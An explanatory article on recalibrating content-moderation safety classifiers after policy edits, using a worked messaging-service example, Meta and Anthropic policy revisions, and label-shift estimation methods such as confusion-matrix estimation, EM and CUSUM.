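# Recalibrating safety classifiers when the definition of unacceptable content changes

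## What a policy edit changes for a safety classifier

Social platforms and AI companies publish content policies, which are rules about what people may post or ask a model to do. Human reviewers can read only a small fraction of the traffic, so operators train a safety classifier, a model that scores how likely a message, an image or another model's output is to break the policy. The operator blocks content that scores above a threshold or sends it to a reviewer.

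A classifier learns from examples that people labelled under the policy in force at the time, and policies change often. Meta lists 25 dated versions of its hate speech rules between May 2018 and February 2024, roughly one every three months. When an edit changes what counts as a violation, the same message can need a different decision, but the classifier still gives it the same score. Recalibration maps the old scores to new ones that match how often content at each score breaks the new rules. The right mapping depends on what changed, and a change in the rules is easy to confuse with a change in how often people break them.

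### Scores, thresholds and a running example

A hypothetical messaging service handles 100,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 contain explicit threats, 2,000 contain dehumanising comparisons (such as calling an ethnic group vermin) and 97,000 contain neither. Its classifier scores each message between 0 and 1 and flags those that score above a threshold the operator has chosen. At that threshold, it flags 90% of the threats, 30% of the comparisons and 1% of everything else. The total is 900 + 600 + 970 = 2,470 flagged messages, a flag rate of 2.47%.

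Nothing so far depends on a policy, but judging which flags were right does. For that, the operator needs a labelling function, which assigns "violating" or "allowed" to each message according to the policy as correctly applied. Suppose the policy bans only threats. Then the violation rate, the share of traffic that breaks the policy in force, is 1%. Recall is the share of violating messages that the classifier flags, here 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are violating, here 900 out of 2,470, or 36%.

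Rare violations tend to produce low precision, such as the 36% here. Wrongly flagging 1% of 97,000 harmless messages gives 970 false positives, which is more than all the threats the classifier catches. Real violation rates can be far lower than 1%. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which draws on 250,000 conversations with its Claude models, reports that requests broke its election rules in about 0.002% of conversations, which would be about five in a sample of that size. Rates can also be much higher. In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) estimated that 7.75% of comments on news topics on Reddit were toxic in 2022, and 12.93% of those on YouTube.

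Raising the threshold usually increases precision and reduces recall, and lowering it does the reverse. An operator chooses a balance between the two for one particular policy.

Now the operator edits the policy to ban dehumanising comparisons as well as threats. People send the same messages as before and the classifier gives them the same scores, so the flag rate stays at 2.47%. But 3,000 messages now break the rules, a violation rate of 3%. The classifier catches 1,500 of them (900 threats and 600 comparisons), so recall drops from 90% to 50%. Precision rises from 36% to 61%, because 600 flags that used to be mistakes are now correct.

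So an operator who watches only precision would record the edit as an improvement. The reverse edit, from banning both to banning only threats, would lower precision from 61% to 36% and raise recall to 90%. Neither edit changes how well the classifier tells one message from another.

### Calibration

A threshold uses only the order of the scores, but some tasks also depend on their values. If an operator wants to estimate how many violations are in a queue, or to weigh the harm of a wrongful block against that of a miss, a score of 0.8 should mean that about 80% of the messages with that score violate the policy. A classifier is calibrated if this correspondence holds at every score. Wu and Resnick caution that a score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily calibrated, and that deep neural networks tend to be overconfident.

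A calibration curve shows, for each score, the share of messages with that score that violate the policy. To draw one, an operator sorts messages into bins by score, has people label a sample from each bin, and plots the violating share against the score. If the classifier is calibrated, the plot is a straight diagonal line.

Expected calibration error compresses the distance from that diagonal into one number. For each bin, take the gap between the average score and the violating share and ignore its sign. Then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of all messages:

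ECE = sum over bins of (messages in bin ÷ all messages) × |average score − violating share|

The running example uses two bins, flagged and unflagged. Under the old policy, 36.4% of flagged messages were violating, as were 100 of the 97,530 unflagged messages, or about 0.1%. If each bin's average score equals its violating share, the calibration error starts at zero. After the edit, the violating shares rise to 60.7% and 1.5%, but the scores stay the same. Weighting each bin's gap by its share of messages gives an error of 0.0247 × 0.243 + 0.9753 × 0.0144 ≈ 0.02.

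That 2% is also the share of traffic made up of changed items, the messages that the old and new policies label differently. The two figures match whenever a classifier starts with zero error and an edit moves labels in only one direction. Each bin's gap is then the fraction of its messages whose label moved, and the weighted average of those fractions is the total share of changed items.

The classifier now misses half of all violations, yet its error is only 0.02. When violations are rare, even a bad classifier can have a low error. Under the old policy, one that scored every message 0 would have had an error of only 0.01.

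### Types of policy edit

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, argue that whether an image is acceptable depends on both the image and the policy in force. They built a test set in which 262 of 265 images are violating under one policy and allowed under another. A policy for medical education, for example, might permit nudity that a family-safe policy would block. To produce the labels, models first record facts about each image, such as whether it contains exposed nudity or has a medical context. A fixed rule for each of seven risk categories then turns those facts into "block" or "pass", and an image counts as unsafe if any rule blocks it. Under this scheme, a policy edit changes a rule but leaves the recorded facts as they were.

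Rewrites differ in which labels they move and in how much trouble they make for a classifier that learned the old version:

- Widening extends an existing ban to more content, so labels move only from allowed to violating. The running example is a widening, if one thinks of threats and comparisons as two forms of abuse.
- Narrowing shrinks a ban, and labels move only from violating to allowed.
- An exception keeps the ban but lifts it in some context, such as satire or news reporting. Labels again move towards allowed, but the classifier now has to notice a context that it may never have had reason to weigh.
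- A new category bans something on a separate subject. In the scheme of Song and colleagues it is one more rule that can block an image, so it can only add violations. The classifier may have seen no violating examples of it, in which case its scores there mean very little.
- Moving a severity line shifts content between grades of violation. Whether this changes any decision depends on the grade at which the operator acts.

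Some edits reword a rule without changing any labels. The real cases below suggest that such edits are common, and comparing the old and new wording is not enough to distinguish them from edits that do change labels.

### Meta's revision of January 2025

Meta rewrote its "hate speech" policy and renamed it "hateful conduct". *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) dates the change to 7 January 2025. The tracked changes on Meta's *Hateful Conduct* page include nearly every type of edit.

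The old text banned certain dehumanising comparisons under Tier 1, the more severe of two tiers. These were comparisons to insects, animals, microbes, certain objects, faeces, filth and disease. The new list keeps the animals and microbes and drops the rest, which narrows the ban (roughly the reverse of the edit in the running example). Meta also now allows insults about mental illness when they concern gender or sexual orientation, though they remain a violation when they target people for a protected characteristic such as religion or ethnicity. Calling a whole group thieves used to fall under Tier 1. The closest new wording, "basic criminality", is among the Tier 2 insults, so the content is still banned but is now treated as less severe. The revision also slightly widened the ban on calls for political exclusion, which now mentions arguing for a group's incarceration.

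Counting deleted lines would overstate the change. The Independent pointed out that the public document only summarises the far more detailed rules that Meta's moderators apply, and that one deleted example, the comparison of Black people to farm equipment, had reappeared under a different bullet. Similarly, Meta removed "filth" from the Tier 1 list, but the Tier 2 insults now include allegations of "dirtiness", so many of the same posts presumably still break the rules.

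The internal materials that The Intercept (2025) obtained include Meta's guide for the people who apply the rules, which is closer to the actual labelling function than the public text is. It illustrates the most significant changes with hypothetical posts, each marked "Allow" or "Remove". A few hundred such examples would be more useful for recalibration than the public text, because each one gives the label for a specific post.

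### Anthropic's revisions of 2025 and 2026

AI developers edit their policies too, and their classifiers act on requests to a model as well as on its outputs. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), in force from 15 September 2025, added a section on malicious compromise of computers, networks and infrastructure. It also narrowed a blanket ban on lobbying and campaign content to cover only deceptive or disruptive uses and the targeting of voters. It reworded the rules on law enforcement, but the company stated that what they allow and prohibit had not changed.

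The next revision took effect on 12 November 2026. Most of it clarifies existing rules, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). For example, a new section on deceptive campaigns collects restrictions that were already in the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation, so a comparison of the two texts would show a new heading with few or no changed rules under it. The rule against abusing the company's models appears to be new. Shanklin (2026) quoted its wording in the headline *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the versions and found that the explicit ban on personalised vote targeting was gone.

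The policy prohibited ordinary campaign speeches until September 2025 and kept a blanket ban on tailoring campaign messages to individual voters' profiles until November 2026. A classifier fitted in 2024 to "political campaign content" would now be wrong about both kinds of request, and it would have become wrong about the first more than a year before the second.

Rijo also noticed that Anthropic used to reserve the right to act against an account if it learned of a violation, and now it may act if it suspects one. This does not change the label of any request. It resembles a lower threshold, because the company can act on weaker evidence under the same rules. The new policy also distinguishes flags from labels. In it, Anthropic tells users that running into an automated block does not by itself indicate a violation, which means that precision is below 100%.

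### Three kinds of shift

Write x for a piece of content and y for its label. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability that a randomly drawn item has this content and this label, and there are two ways to split it:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

In the first split, P(x) is how common each kind of content is, regardless of how it is judged. P(y|x), the labelling function, is the probability that content x is violating. It is 0 or 1 where the rule is clear, and in between where the policy is vague enough that careful reviewers disagree. In the second split, P(y) is the violation rate, and P(x|y) describes what violating content and allowed content each look like.

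Each kind of shift holds one of these factors fixed while another moves.

- In covariate shift, P(y|x) stays fixed and P(x) moves. People post different things, and the rules are the same.
- In base-rate shift, P(x|y) stays fixed and P(y) moves. Violations become more or less common, but violating content as a class looks the way it did, and so does allowed content.
- In a rule change, P(y|x) moves. In the pure case P(x) stays fixed: the same content keeps arriving, and some of it gets a different label.

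Most of the literature calls base-rate shift "label shift" or "prior probability shift", meaning that the proportions of the labels have changed but their definitions have not. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a disease that becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same. The chapter uses "concept shift" for redefined labels, and one of its examples is a revision of the diagnostic criteria for mental illness. An engineer who takes "label shift" to mean redefined labels and searches for it after a policy edit will find plenty of well-developed corrections, but they all assume that P(x|y) has not changed.

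Wu and Resnick tie the choice between base-rate shift and covariate shift to whether the label causes the content or the content causes the label. Base-rate shift is natural where the label comes first, as when a buyer already likes a product and then writes the review. Covariate shift suits cases where the content comes first and someone judges it afterwards, as when other shoppers decide whether that review was helpful. Content moderation has some of both. A person who sets out to threaten someone writes a threat, so a wave of threats behaves like base-rate shift. But text is judged "violating" after it is written, so a policy edit can change the label without anybody writing differently.

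### The same violation rate by two routes

In a second case, the messaging service keeps its old policy, which bans only threats, but threats rise from 1% to 3% of traffic during a public crisis. The shares of all other content shrink proportionally. The violation rate is now 3%, the same as after the policy edit, but almost everything else differs from that case. The last column of the table adds a third case, in which the old policy still applies, comparisons double to 4% of traffic, and the share of harmless messages falls by the same amount.

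| | Old policy, normal traffic | New policy, same traffic | Old policy, surge in threats | Old policy, surge in comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 1% | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Comparisons | 2% | 2% | 1.96% | 4% |
| Everything else | 97% | 97% | 95.04% | 95% |
| Violation rate | 1% | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Flag rate | 2.47% | 2.47% | 4.24% | 3.05% |
| Recall | 90% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 36% | 61% | 64% | 30% |
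| Share of allowed content flagged | 1.59% | 1.00% | 1.59% | 2.17% |

The surge in threats is a base-rate shift. Recall stays at 90% and the classifier still flags 1.59% of allowed messages, because the mix of messages within each class has not changed. The labelling function has not changed either, so the surge is also a covariate shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift* notes that the two kinds of shift can coincide when the content fully determines the label. The operator would notice the surge at once because flags would rise by 72%.

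After the policy edit, the flag count stays the same, but the classifier misses 1,500 violations a day (1,400 comparisons and 100 threats), compared with 300 a day during the surge.

The difference comes from P(x|y). The violating class consisted entirely of threats under the old policy, but under the new one it is one third threats and two thirds comparisons. Recall is therefore 50%, the average of 90% for threats and 30% for comparisons, weighted by those proportions. The allowed class lost its comparisons, which the classifier flagged fairly often, so the share of allowed content that it flags fell from 1.59% to 1.00%. A rule change alters P(y|x) by definition, but when it relabels part of the traffic, it generally alters P(y) and P(x|y) too.

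An operator who knew that the violation rate had reached 3%, and who assumed that recall and the false-flag rate were unchanged, would therefore expect a flag rate of 0.90 × 3% + 0.0159 × 97% = 4.24%, the same as in the surge. The observed flag rate is 2.47%, which under the same assumptions implies a violation rate of 1%, the rate before the edit. Standard methods for estimating a violation rate from unlabelled traffic rely on this kind of arithmetic, and they cannot detect a pure rule change because it does not alter that traffic.

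The surge in comparisons is a covariate shift without a base-rate shift. The flag rate rises by almost a quarter with no more violations than before, so a busier review queue does not prove that the violation rate has risen. The surge also illustrates Wu and Resnick's point that the calibration curve can change even when the labelling function does not. Threats and comparisons can get the same score. When comparisons, which the old policy allows, make up more of the messages at that score, the violating share of flagged messages drops from 36% to 30%, although every message keeps its label.

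Real traffic rarely stays the same while a policy changes, but a study can keep the content fixed. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform, and had expert moderators sort them into four levels from safe to high-risk. They then revised the policy, including by adding fine-grained exemptions, which changed the labels of 10,000 posts but not the content of any. A model fine-tuned for the task had an average precision of 77.2% and an average recall of 76.6% under the original policy, compared with 65.1% and 65.6% under the revised one.

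Precision and recall both fell in Lu and colleagues' study, whereas in the running example one rose as the other fell. Lu and colleagues average over all four levels, including "safe", so a relabelled post that the model leaves at its old level lowers precision at that level and recall at the new one. Their revision also relabelled a fifth of the posts, all on one contentious subject, while the edit in the running example affects one message in fifty.

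## Estimating a new violation rate from unlabelled traffic

Suppose the policy stays the same but people start breaking it more often. The operator of the messaging service sees the flag rate rise from 2.47% to 4.24% and wants to know how many violations that represents, preferably before reviewers label a new sample. Good methods exist for this if the change is a base-rate shift, meaning that violating messages and allowed messages each look the way they did before.

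### From the flag rate to the violation rate

The obvious approach is to count the flags and report the total as the number of violations. Researchers call this "classify and count", and it is biased, because some flags are mistakes and some violations get no flag. Write TPR (true-positive rate) for recall, and FPR (false-positive rate) for the share of allowed messages that the classifier flags. Then

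flag rate = TPR × violation rate + FPR × (1 − violation rate)

In the running example, TPR is 90% and FPR is 1.59%. Counting flags gives a violation rate of 2.47% on normal traffic, where the true rate is 1%, and 4.24% during the surge in threats, where the true rate is 3%. It also understates the increase, since violations triple while flags rise by only 72%. For this classifier, false positives and missed violations cancel only when 13.7% of messages are violating. Counting flags overstates the violation rate below that point and understates it above.

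Solving the equation for the violation rate gives the estimator known as adjusted classify and count:

violation rate = (flag rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For the surge, this gives (4.24 − 1.59) ÷ (90 − 1.59) = 3.0%, which is correct. The operator needs no new labels, because the flag rate (4.24%) comes from the new traffic and the other two numbers come from a sample that people labelled before the surge.

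Reusing the old TPR and FPR is safe only under base-rate shift. During the surge in comparisons, the formula returns 1.7% although the violation rate is still 1%, because it counts the extra false positives as violations.

### Black Box Shift Estimation

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extended this calculation to any number of categories and gave it error bounds. They later learned that epidemiologists had used the same estimator in 1966. Their version, Black Box Shift Estimation, would suit a classifier that sorts messages into, say, threats, spam, sexual content and allowed content. It has three steps:

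1. On the old labelled sample, fill in a confusion matrix C. Each cell holds the share of all messages that the classifier puts in one category and that really belong to another (or the same) one.
2. On the new traffic, record the share of messages that the classifier puts in each category. Call this list of shares μ.
3. Solve C × w = μ. Each entry of w is the new rate of a category divided by its old rate.

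With only two categories, violating and allowed, the surge in threats gives two equations:

0.90% × w(violating) + 1.57% × w(allowed) = 4.24%

0.10% × w(violating) + 97.43% × w(allowed) = 95.76%

The solution is w(violating) = 3 and w(allowed) = 0.98. Violations are three times as common as before, and allowed messages make up a slightly smaller share of traffic.

The equations have a unique solution only if the confusion matrix is invertible. With two categories that are both present in the old sample, this means that TPR and FPR differ. If they were equal, the classifier would flag the same share of messages whatever the violation rate was. With more categories, the condition also fails if the classifier never predicts one of them, which can easily happen when that category is rare. Lipton and colleagues suggest merging the affected categories, or filling the matrix with the classifier's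 probabilities instead of its final decisions.

Invertibility is a weak requirement, because the estimate converges on the true rate as the samples grow even if the classifier is biased, inaccurate or uncalibrated. Convergence may be slow, however, because the bound on the squared error grows with 1/σ², where σ measures how well the confusion matrix separates the categories. Even for a perfect classifier, σ is no larger than the share of the rarest category in the labelled data, which is 1% in the running example. Lipton and colleagues therefore advise labelling equal numbers of examples from each category when it is possible to choose which examples to label.

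Noise can also make the estimated violation rate negative. This would happen if the flag rate fell to 1.5% on a quiet day, below the measured FPR. Lipton and colleagues set negative estimates to zero.

The same reasoning gives a test for whether the violation rate has changed. If the assumptions hold, the rate has changed if and only if the distribution of the classifier's outputs has changed, so the operator can compare old and new outputs with a standard two-sample test such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov. Lipton and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits after removing some of the fives from the training data. They compared it with a test on the images themselves at one shift, where half of the fives were gone. Their test detected the change more reliably, and it improved as they trained the classifier further.

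However, any change in traffic that affects the scores can trigger the test, including the surge in comparisons, which adds no violations. Lipton and colleagues recommend adjusting a classifier only after the test detects a shift, because a correction based on noise can make the classifier worse.

### Noise when violations are rare

The calculation so far assumes that the TPR and FPR are known exactly. In practice the operator estimates them from labels, and at low violation rates a small error in the FPR causes a large relative error in the estimated violation rate.

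Suppose reviewers have labelled 2,000 allowed messages. At a true FPR of 1.59%, the classifier should flag about 32 of them, but chance alone makes 26 or 37 quite likely. With 26, the operator would estimate an FPR of 1.3% and conclude that 1.3% of normal traffic is violating. With 37, the estimates would be 1.85% and 0.7%. More formally, the standard error of the FPR is

√(0.0159 × 0.9841 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.28 percentage points

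and the standard error this adds to the violation rate is 0.28 × (1 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.016) ≈ 0.31 points. That is nearly a third of the quantity being estimated. Getting it down to 0.1 points would take almost 20,000 labelled negatives.

The other sources of noise are much smaller. If the operator had measured recall on only 100 violations, the standard error of recall would be 3 points, but this would add only about 0.03 points of error to the estimated violation rate. Sampling noise in one day's flag rate adds about 0.06 points of error.

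For a single estimate, the classifier may not be worth using. Labelling 2,000 random messages from the new traffic and counting the violations would give a standard error of 0.22 points, without assuming that anything had stayed the same. Wu and Resnick also conclude that a classifier adds little to a one-off estimate, and that it is worth using when one labelled sample can serve many later datasets.

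A change in the violation rate is also easier to measure than the rate itself. An error in the FPR affects the estimates before and after the surge almost equally, so it nearly cancels out in the difference, which is (4.24 − 2.47) ÷ (90 − 1.59) = 2.0 points. If this is a base-rate shift, the operator can be fairly sure that the violation rate rose by two points, even without knowing whether it went from 0.7% to 2.7% or from 1.3% to 3.3%.

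At much lower violation rates, the estimated levels are useless. An error of 0.3 percentage points is 150 times the 0.002% rate that Anthropic reported for its election rules.

### Expectation-maximisation

Thresholds throw away information, because a message that barely passes counts the same as one that the classifier is almost certain about. Saerens and colleagues published a method in 2002 that uses the scores themselves. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, set it out as follows, here for two categories:

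1. Guess that the new violation rate equals the old one.
2. Adjust every score in the new traffic to fit the current guess, by weighting the probability of "violating" by the guessed rate over the old rate, weighting "allowed" in the same way, and rescaling so that the two add up to 1.
3. Average the adjusted scores. The average is the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops moving.

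Expectation-maximisation (EM) estimates the new violation rate from the classifier's scores. If the scores are calibrated, their average on the old traffic equals the old violation rate. A higher average on the new traffic suggests that violations have become more common. If they have, each ambiguous message is also more likely to be a violation than its old score implied, so the average should be higher still. EM therefore adjusts the scores and averages them again, and each round adds a smaller correction than the last.

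In the running example, 36.4% of flagged messages and 0.1% of other messages were violating before the surge. If each message's score is the share for its group, 0.364 or 0.001, the successive guesses at the new violation rate start from 1% and go to 1.6%, 2.2%, 2.6%, 2.8%, 2.9% and 3.0%, where they settle.

The final value is the maximum likelihood estimate, the violation rate that makes the observed scores most probable. Alexandari and colleagues proved that the likelihood function is concave, so the procedure cannot get stuck on a solution that is only locally best.

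### Why EM needs calibrated scores

EM treats scores as probabilities, so the operator has to calibrate them first. A popular method is temperature scaling, which makes overconfident scores less extreme by dividing a neural network's raw outputs by a single constant before turning them into probabilities. But Alexandari and colleagues found it can leave a systematic bias, meaning that the average predicted probability of a category differs from its real share.

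Suppose a classifier's scores average 1.5% on traffic in which 1% of messages are violating. If the operator enters 1% as the old rate and runs EM on unchanged traffic, the first round raises the estimate to 1.5% and later rounds raise it further, even though the violation rate hasn't changed. Alexandari and colleagues conjecture that dividing by the old rate in step 2 causes the problem. An error of half a percentage point is small relative to an old rate of 50%, but large relative to the 1% often seen in content moderation.

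They offer two fixes. The first adds a constant for each category to temperature scaling, which removes most of the bias. With two categories, this "bias-corrected" version is the same as Platt scaling, an older technique that fits an S-shaped curve with a slope and an intercept to the labelled data. The second computes the old rate by averaging the classifier's scores on old data instead of counting the labels. They prove that, with enough data, the operator must do this for EM to leave the estimate unchanged when the traffic hasn't changed.

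Alexandari and colleagues tested EM on a classifier that graded retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, changing the share of healthy eyes from 73% to 50%. With temperature scaling and an old rate taken from the labels, EM cut the classifier's accuracy by about 65 percentage points. When the old rate came from averaging the classifier's scores instead, EM raised accuracy by between 2 and 3 points. With bias-corrected scaling, the gain was around 4 points, and the source of the old rate hardly mattered.

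Calibration also determines whether EM beats the confusion matrix method. Alexandari and colleagues simulated large shifts with 8,000 examples on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten categories, and measured the squared error of the estimated ratios (the w of Black Box Shift Estimation). The median error was 0.0080 for EM on uncalibrated scores and 0.0009 for the confusion matrix method with probabilities. Bias-corrected calibration reduced EM's median error to 0.0002. For small shifts, calibrated EM and the confusion matrix method did equally well.

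### Why the two methods are related

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) showed in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that EM and the confusion matrix method work in much the same way. The confusion matrix method summarises each message by the classifier's decision, and EM uses a calibrated score. Both learn from old labelled data how that summary is distributed among violating and among allowed messages, then find the mixture of the two distributions that best matches the new traffic.

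On this account, a confusion matrix is a crude form of calibration. It gives every flagged message the same probability of being a violation (36.4% in the running example) and every other message a probability of 0.1%. Those probabilities are right on average, which is why both methods arrived at 3.0% above. But the matrix ignores differences among flagged messages, which makes the estimate noisier.

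To check that this explained EM's advantage, Garg and colleagues ran the maximum likelihood method on probabilities taken from a confusion matrix, and it did about as well as Black Box Shift Estimation. With finer calibration, its squared error was 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the size of the shift. But their experiments started from equally common categories, so they don't show how much of this advantage remains when one category makes up 1% of the data.

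Garg and colleagues also split the error of the maximum likelihood estimate into two parts. One comes from limited new traffic and shrinks as more arrives. The other comes from miscalibration, which more traffic doesn't reduce. A large platform has practically unlimited unlabelled traffic, so miscalibration will usually cause most of the error, and only better labels on old data can reduce it.

Real traffic also contains messages that resemble neither the old violations nor the old allowed content, such as a new kind of spam. Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, proved that a small share of such messages adds only limited error to the maximum likelihood estimate, whatever the messages look like. With k categories and n messages, the squared error stays below a constant times the sum of that share and a sampling term of roughly k × log(n/k) ÷ n.

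The estimate is guaranteed to tolerate only a little contamination. With two categories and 100,000 messages, the sampling term is about 0.02%, so contamination is harmless by this standard only if it affects far fewer than 22 messages a day. Beyond that, the error bound grows with the square root of the contaminated share, which is large compared with a violation rate of 1%. The contamination result also assumes that the scores are the true probabilities. Lecestre shows separately that calibrated scores are enough for the estimate to converge when there is no contamination.

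### Two assumptions about what stays the same

All the estimators above assume stable class-conditional scores, meaning that the score distributions of violating and allowed messages each stay the same. The operator can instead assume a stable calibration curve, meaning that a message with a given score is as likely to be violating as before. They then use the old curve to convert each new score to a probability, and average these probabilities to estimate the violation rate.

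Wu and Resnick's Calibrate-Extrapolate framework makes this choice explicit. In the calibration phase, people label a sample from a base dataset, which yields the joint distribution of scores and labels. In the extrapolation phase, the analyst applies the classifier to a new dataset and carries over either the calibration curve or the class-conditional score distributions. To carry over the class-conditional distributions, Wu and Resnick use a mixture model. They try many possible violation rates and keep the one for which the mixture of the base dataset's two distributions is closest to the new dataset's score distribution.

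The table applies both assumptions to the running example, using only whether a message was flagged.

| | Normal traffic | Surge in threats | Surge in comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Counting flags | 2.47% | 4.24% | 3.05% |
| Stable calibration curve | 1% | 1.64% | 1.21% |
| Stable class-conditional scores | 1% | 3% | 1.66% |

Assuming a stable calibration curve makes the estimate less sensitive to changes in the flag rate. Each extra percentage point on the flag rate adds 0.36 points to the estimate, because under the old curve 36% of flags count as correct however many there are. The estimate must also stay within the curve's range, here 0.1% to 36.4%. If class-conditional scores are assumed stable instead, each extra point on the flag rate adds 1.13 points, and the estimate can reach 0% or 100%. The calibration-curve estimate misses most of the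 increase in the surge in threats, but it has the smaller error in the surge in comparisons, where neither assumption holds.

The choice between assuming a stable calibration curve and assuming stable class-conditional scores matters less with a better classifier. Wu and Resnick simulated a rise in the true rate from 20% to 60% with stable class-conditional scores, then applied the calibration curve. The estimate was 53% with a strong classifier and 24% with a weak one. The error was larger when they made the opposite mistake and used the mixture model on data with a stable calibration curve. With a weak classifier and a true rate of 33%, the estimate was 98%.

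### Toxic comments on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube

Wu and Resnick then applied both assumptions to real comments for each week of 2022. They collected widely shared news stories and kept the 15,564 that had at least ten comments on each of the three platforms. For each story, they drew the same number of comments from each platform, so that no platform would look worse just because a controversial story was more popular there.

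The study used Perspective API, a public classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity. To calibrate it, the study sampled about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021, taking extra from the score ranges where comments were scarce. Five crowdworkers judged each comment, and the majority decided its label. The study extrapolated all later estimates from this one month.

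An estimated 9.39% of comments on Twitter/X were toxic, a rate between those of Reddit and YouTube. Adding up the raw scores as if they were probabilities gave figures far too high on all three platforms.

The samples were large enough to make the ordinary confidence intervals fairly narrow, but the two assumptions gave quite different results. Scores in 2022 were often lower than in the base month, and assuming stable class-conditional scores turned these dips into much larger falls in estimated toxicity. Towards the end of the year, Twitter/X's estimated toxicity was even lower than Reddit's under stable class-conditional scores but higher under a stable calibration curve.

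In May 2022, Perspective API changed and began to return much lower scores for many comments. Wu and Resnick rescored their labelled sample and fitted a new curve. The estimates based on calibration curves then stayed at about the same level, while the other estimates dropped sharply. Toxicity is unlikely to have undergone a sudden and lasting fall on all three platforms that same week, so Wu and Resnick take this as a reason to prefer the calibration curve for this task. The evidence is suggestive at best, because a method that damps every change would also produce steady estimates.

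They also propose running two independent classifiers to see under which assumption their estimates agree, a check that needs no new labels. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement does not prove the assumption is right, because both classifiers could make the same mistake.

### Detecting a shift as it happens

The methods so far compare one batch of traffic with another. An operator may instead want an alarm soon after violations begin to rise, without too many false alarms. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (Evans and G'Sell, 2021) adapts CUSUM, a classic procedure, to this problem.

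For each message, CUSUM needs the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the message is under the new violation rate divided by how probable it is under the old one. Modelling the text of messages well enough to compute this directly would be very hard. Under base-rate shift, however, it depends only on the calibrated score:

likelihood ratio = (new rate ÷ old rate) × score + ((1 − new rate) ÷ (1 − old rate)) × (1 − score)

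For a rise from 1% to 3%, a flagged message with a score of 0.364 has a ratio of 1.72, and an unflagged one with a score of 0.001 has a ratio of 0.98. CUSUM keeps a running product of these ratios, resets it to 1 whenever it falls below 1, and raises an alarm when it passes a limit. The many small reductions outweigh the occasional large increases on normal traffic, but not during the surge. With a limit of 1,000, the alarm would come after about 1,300 messages on average, or roughly 20 minutes at 100,000 messages a day. Raising the limit makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of a real rise.

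The operator rarely knows the new rate in advance, so Evans and G'Sell average over a range of plausible values. They tested this on records of 5,720 feverish patients aged 15 or under from three Vietnamese hospitals, 30% of whom had dengue, by simulating an outbreak that raised the share to 68%. They set each procedure to give one false alarm per 500 patients on average. Procedures that used a classifier's predicted probabilities raised the alarm after about 26 patients, whether or not they were given the new rate. A procedure that used every patient's true diagnosis did so after 12. Reducing the probabilities to yes-or-no predictions made detection slower.

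Detection speed depends heavily on the assumption that only the base rate changes. In a simulation where that was true, and the base rate rose from 40% to 70%, the average delay was 29 observations. When Evans and G'Sell also moved the two classes slightly towards each other, the delay rose to 70. When the classes moved so far that they swapped sides, it reached 541, which is longer than the average wait for a false alarm. A general-purpose test on the same scores, which makes no assumption about the kind of change, took 177. If people send more threats and also reword them to get past the classifier, the general-purpose test may well be the safer choice, although it cannot identify what has changed.

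## Adjusting scores and thresholds to a new violation rate

Midway through the surge in threats, the messaging service's operator estimates that 3% of messages are violations, up from 1%. The classifier's scores still reflect the old rate, so a flagged message gets the same score as before, although it is now much more likely to be a violation. If the change is a base-rate shift, the operator can correct every score with one multiplication.

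### The prior-correction formula

The correction is simplest in odds, the probability that a message is violating divided by the probability that it is not. On normal traffic, 36.4% of flagged messages are violating, which corresponds to odds of 0.573. By Bayes' theorem, the odds for a message with a given score are the product of two factors:

odds given the score = odds for a random message × (frequency of the score among violating messages ÷ its frequency among allowed messages)

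Under base-rate shift, the second factor stays the same and only the first one moves. With p for the old violation rate and q for the new one,

new odds = old odds × [q ÷ (1 − q)] ÷ [p ÷ (1 − p)]

Dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds turns them back into a probability.

In the surge, the odds multiplier is (0.03 ÷ 0.97) ÷ (0.01 ÷ 0.99) = 3.06. It raises the odds that a flagged message is violating from 0.573 to 1.755, or from a probability of 36% to 64%. For an unflagged message, the probability rises from 0.10% to 0.31%. Out of 100,000 messages during the surge, 2,700 of the 4,238 flagged ones and 300 of the 95,762 unflagged ones are violating, which matches both adjusted probabilities.

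Expectation-maximisation uses the same formula in each round, with its current estimate in place of q. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives the version for any number of categories, which multiplies each category's probability by its new rate divided by its old rate, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Even a perfect model of the old traffic needs this correction. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, start with two equally common categories, then make one four times as common as the other. The best possible classifier for the old data is then miscalibrated on the new data. Correcting a simple classifier with estimated rates gave almost the same result as correcting it with the true rates.

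The formula can also correct scores from a classifier trained on data with a higher violation rate than real traffic. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers of medical classifiers often train them on more balanced data than the data they are used on. Suppose the messaging service had trained its classifier on equal numbers of violating and allowed messages. A score of 0.9 would mean odds of 9 in the training data but only 9 ÷ 99 ≈ 0.09 in traffic with a 1% violation rate, or a probability of about 8%.

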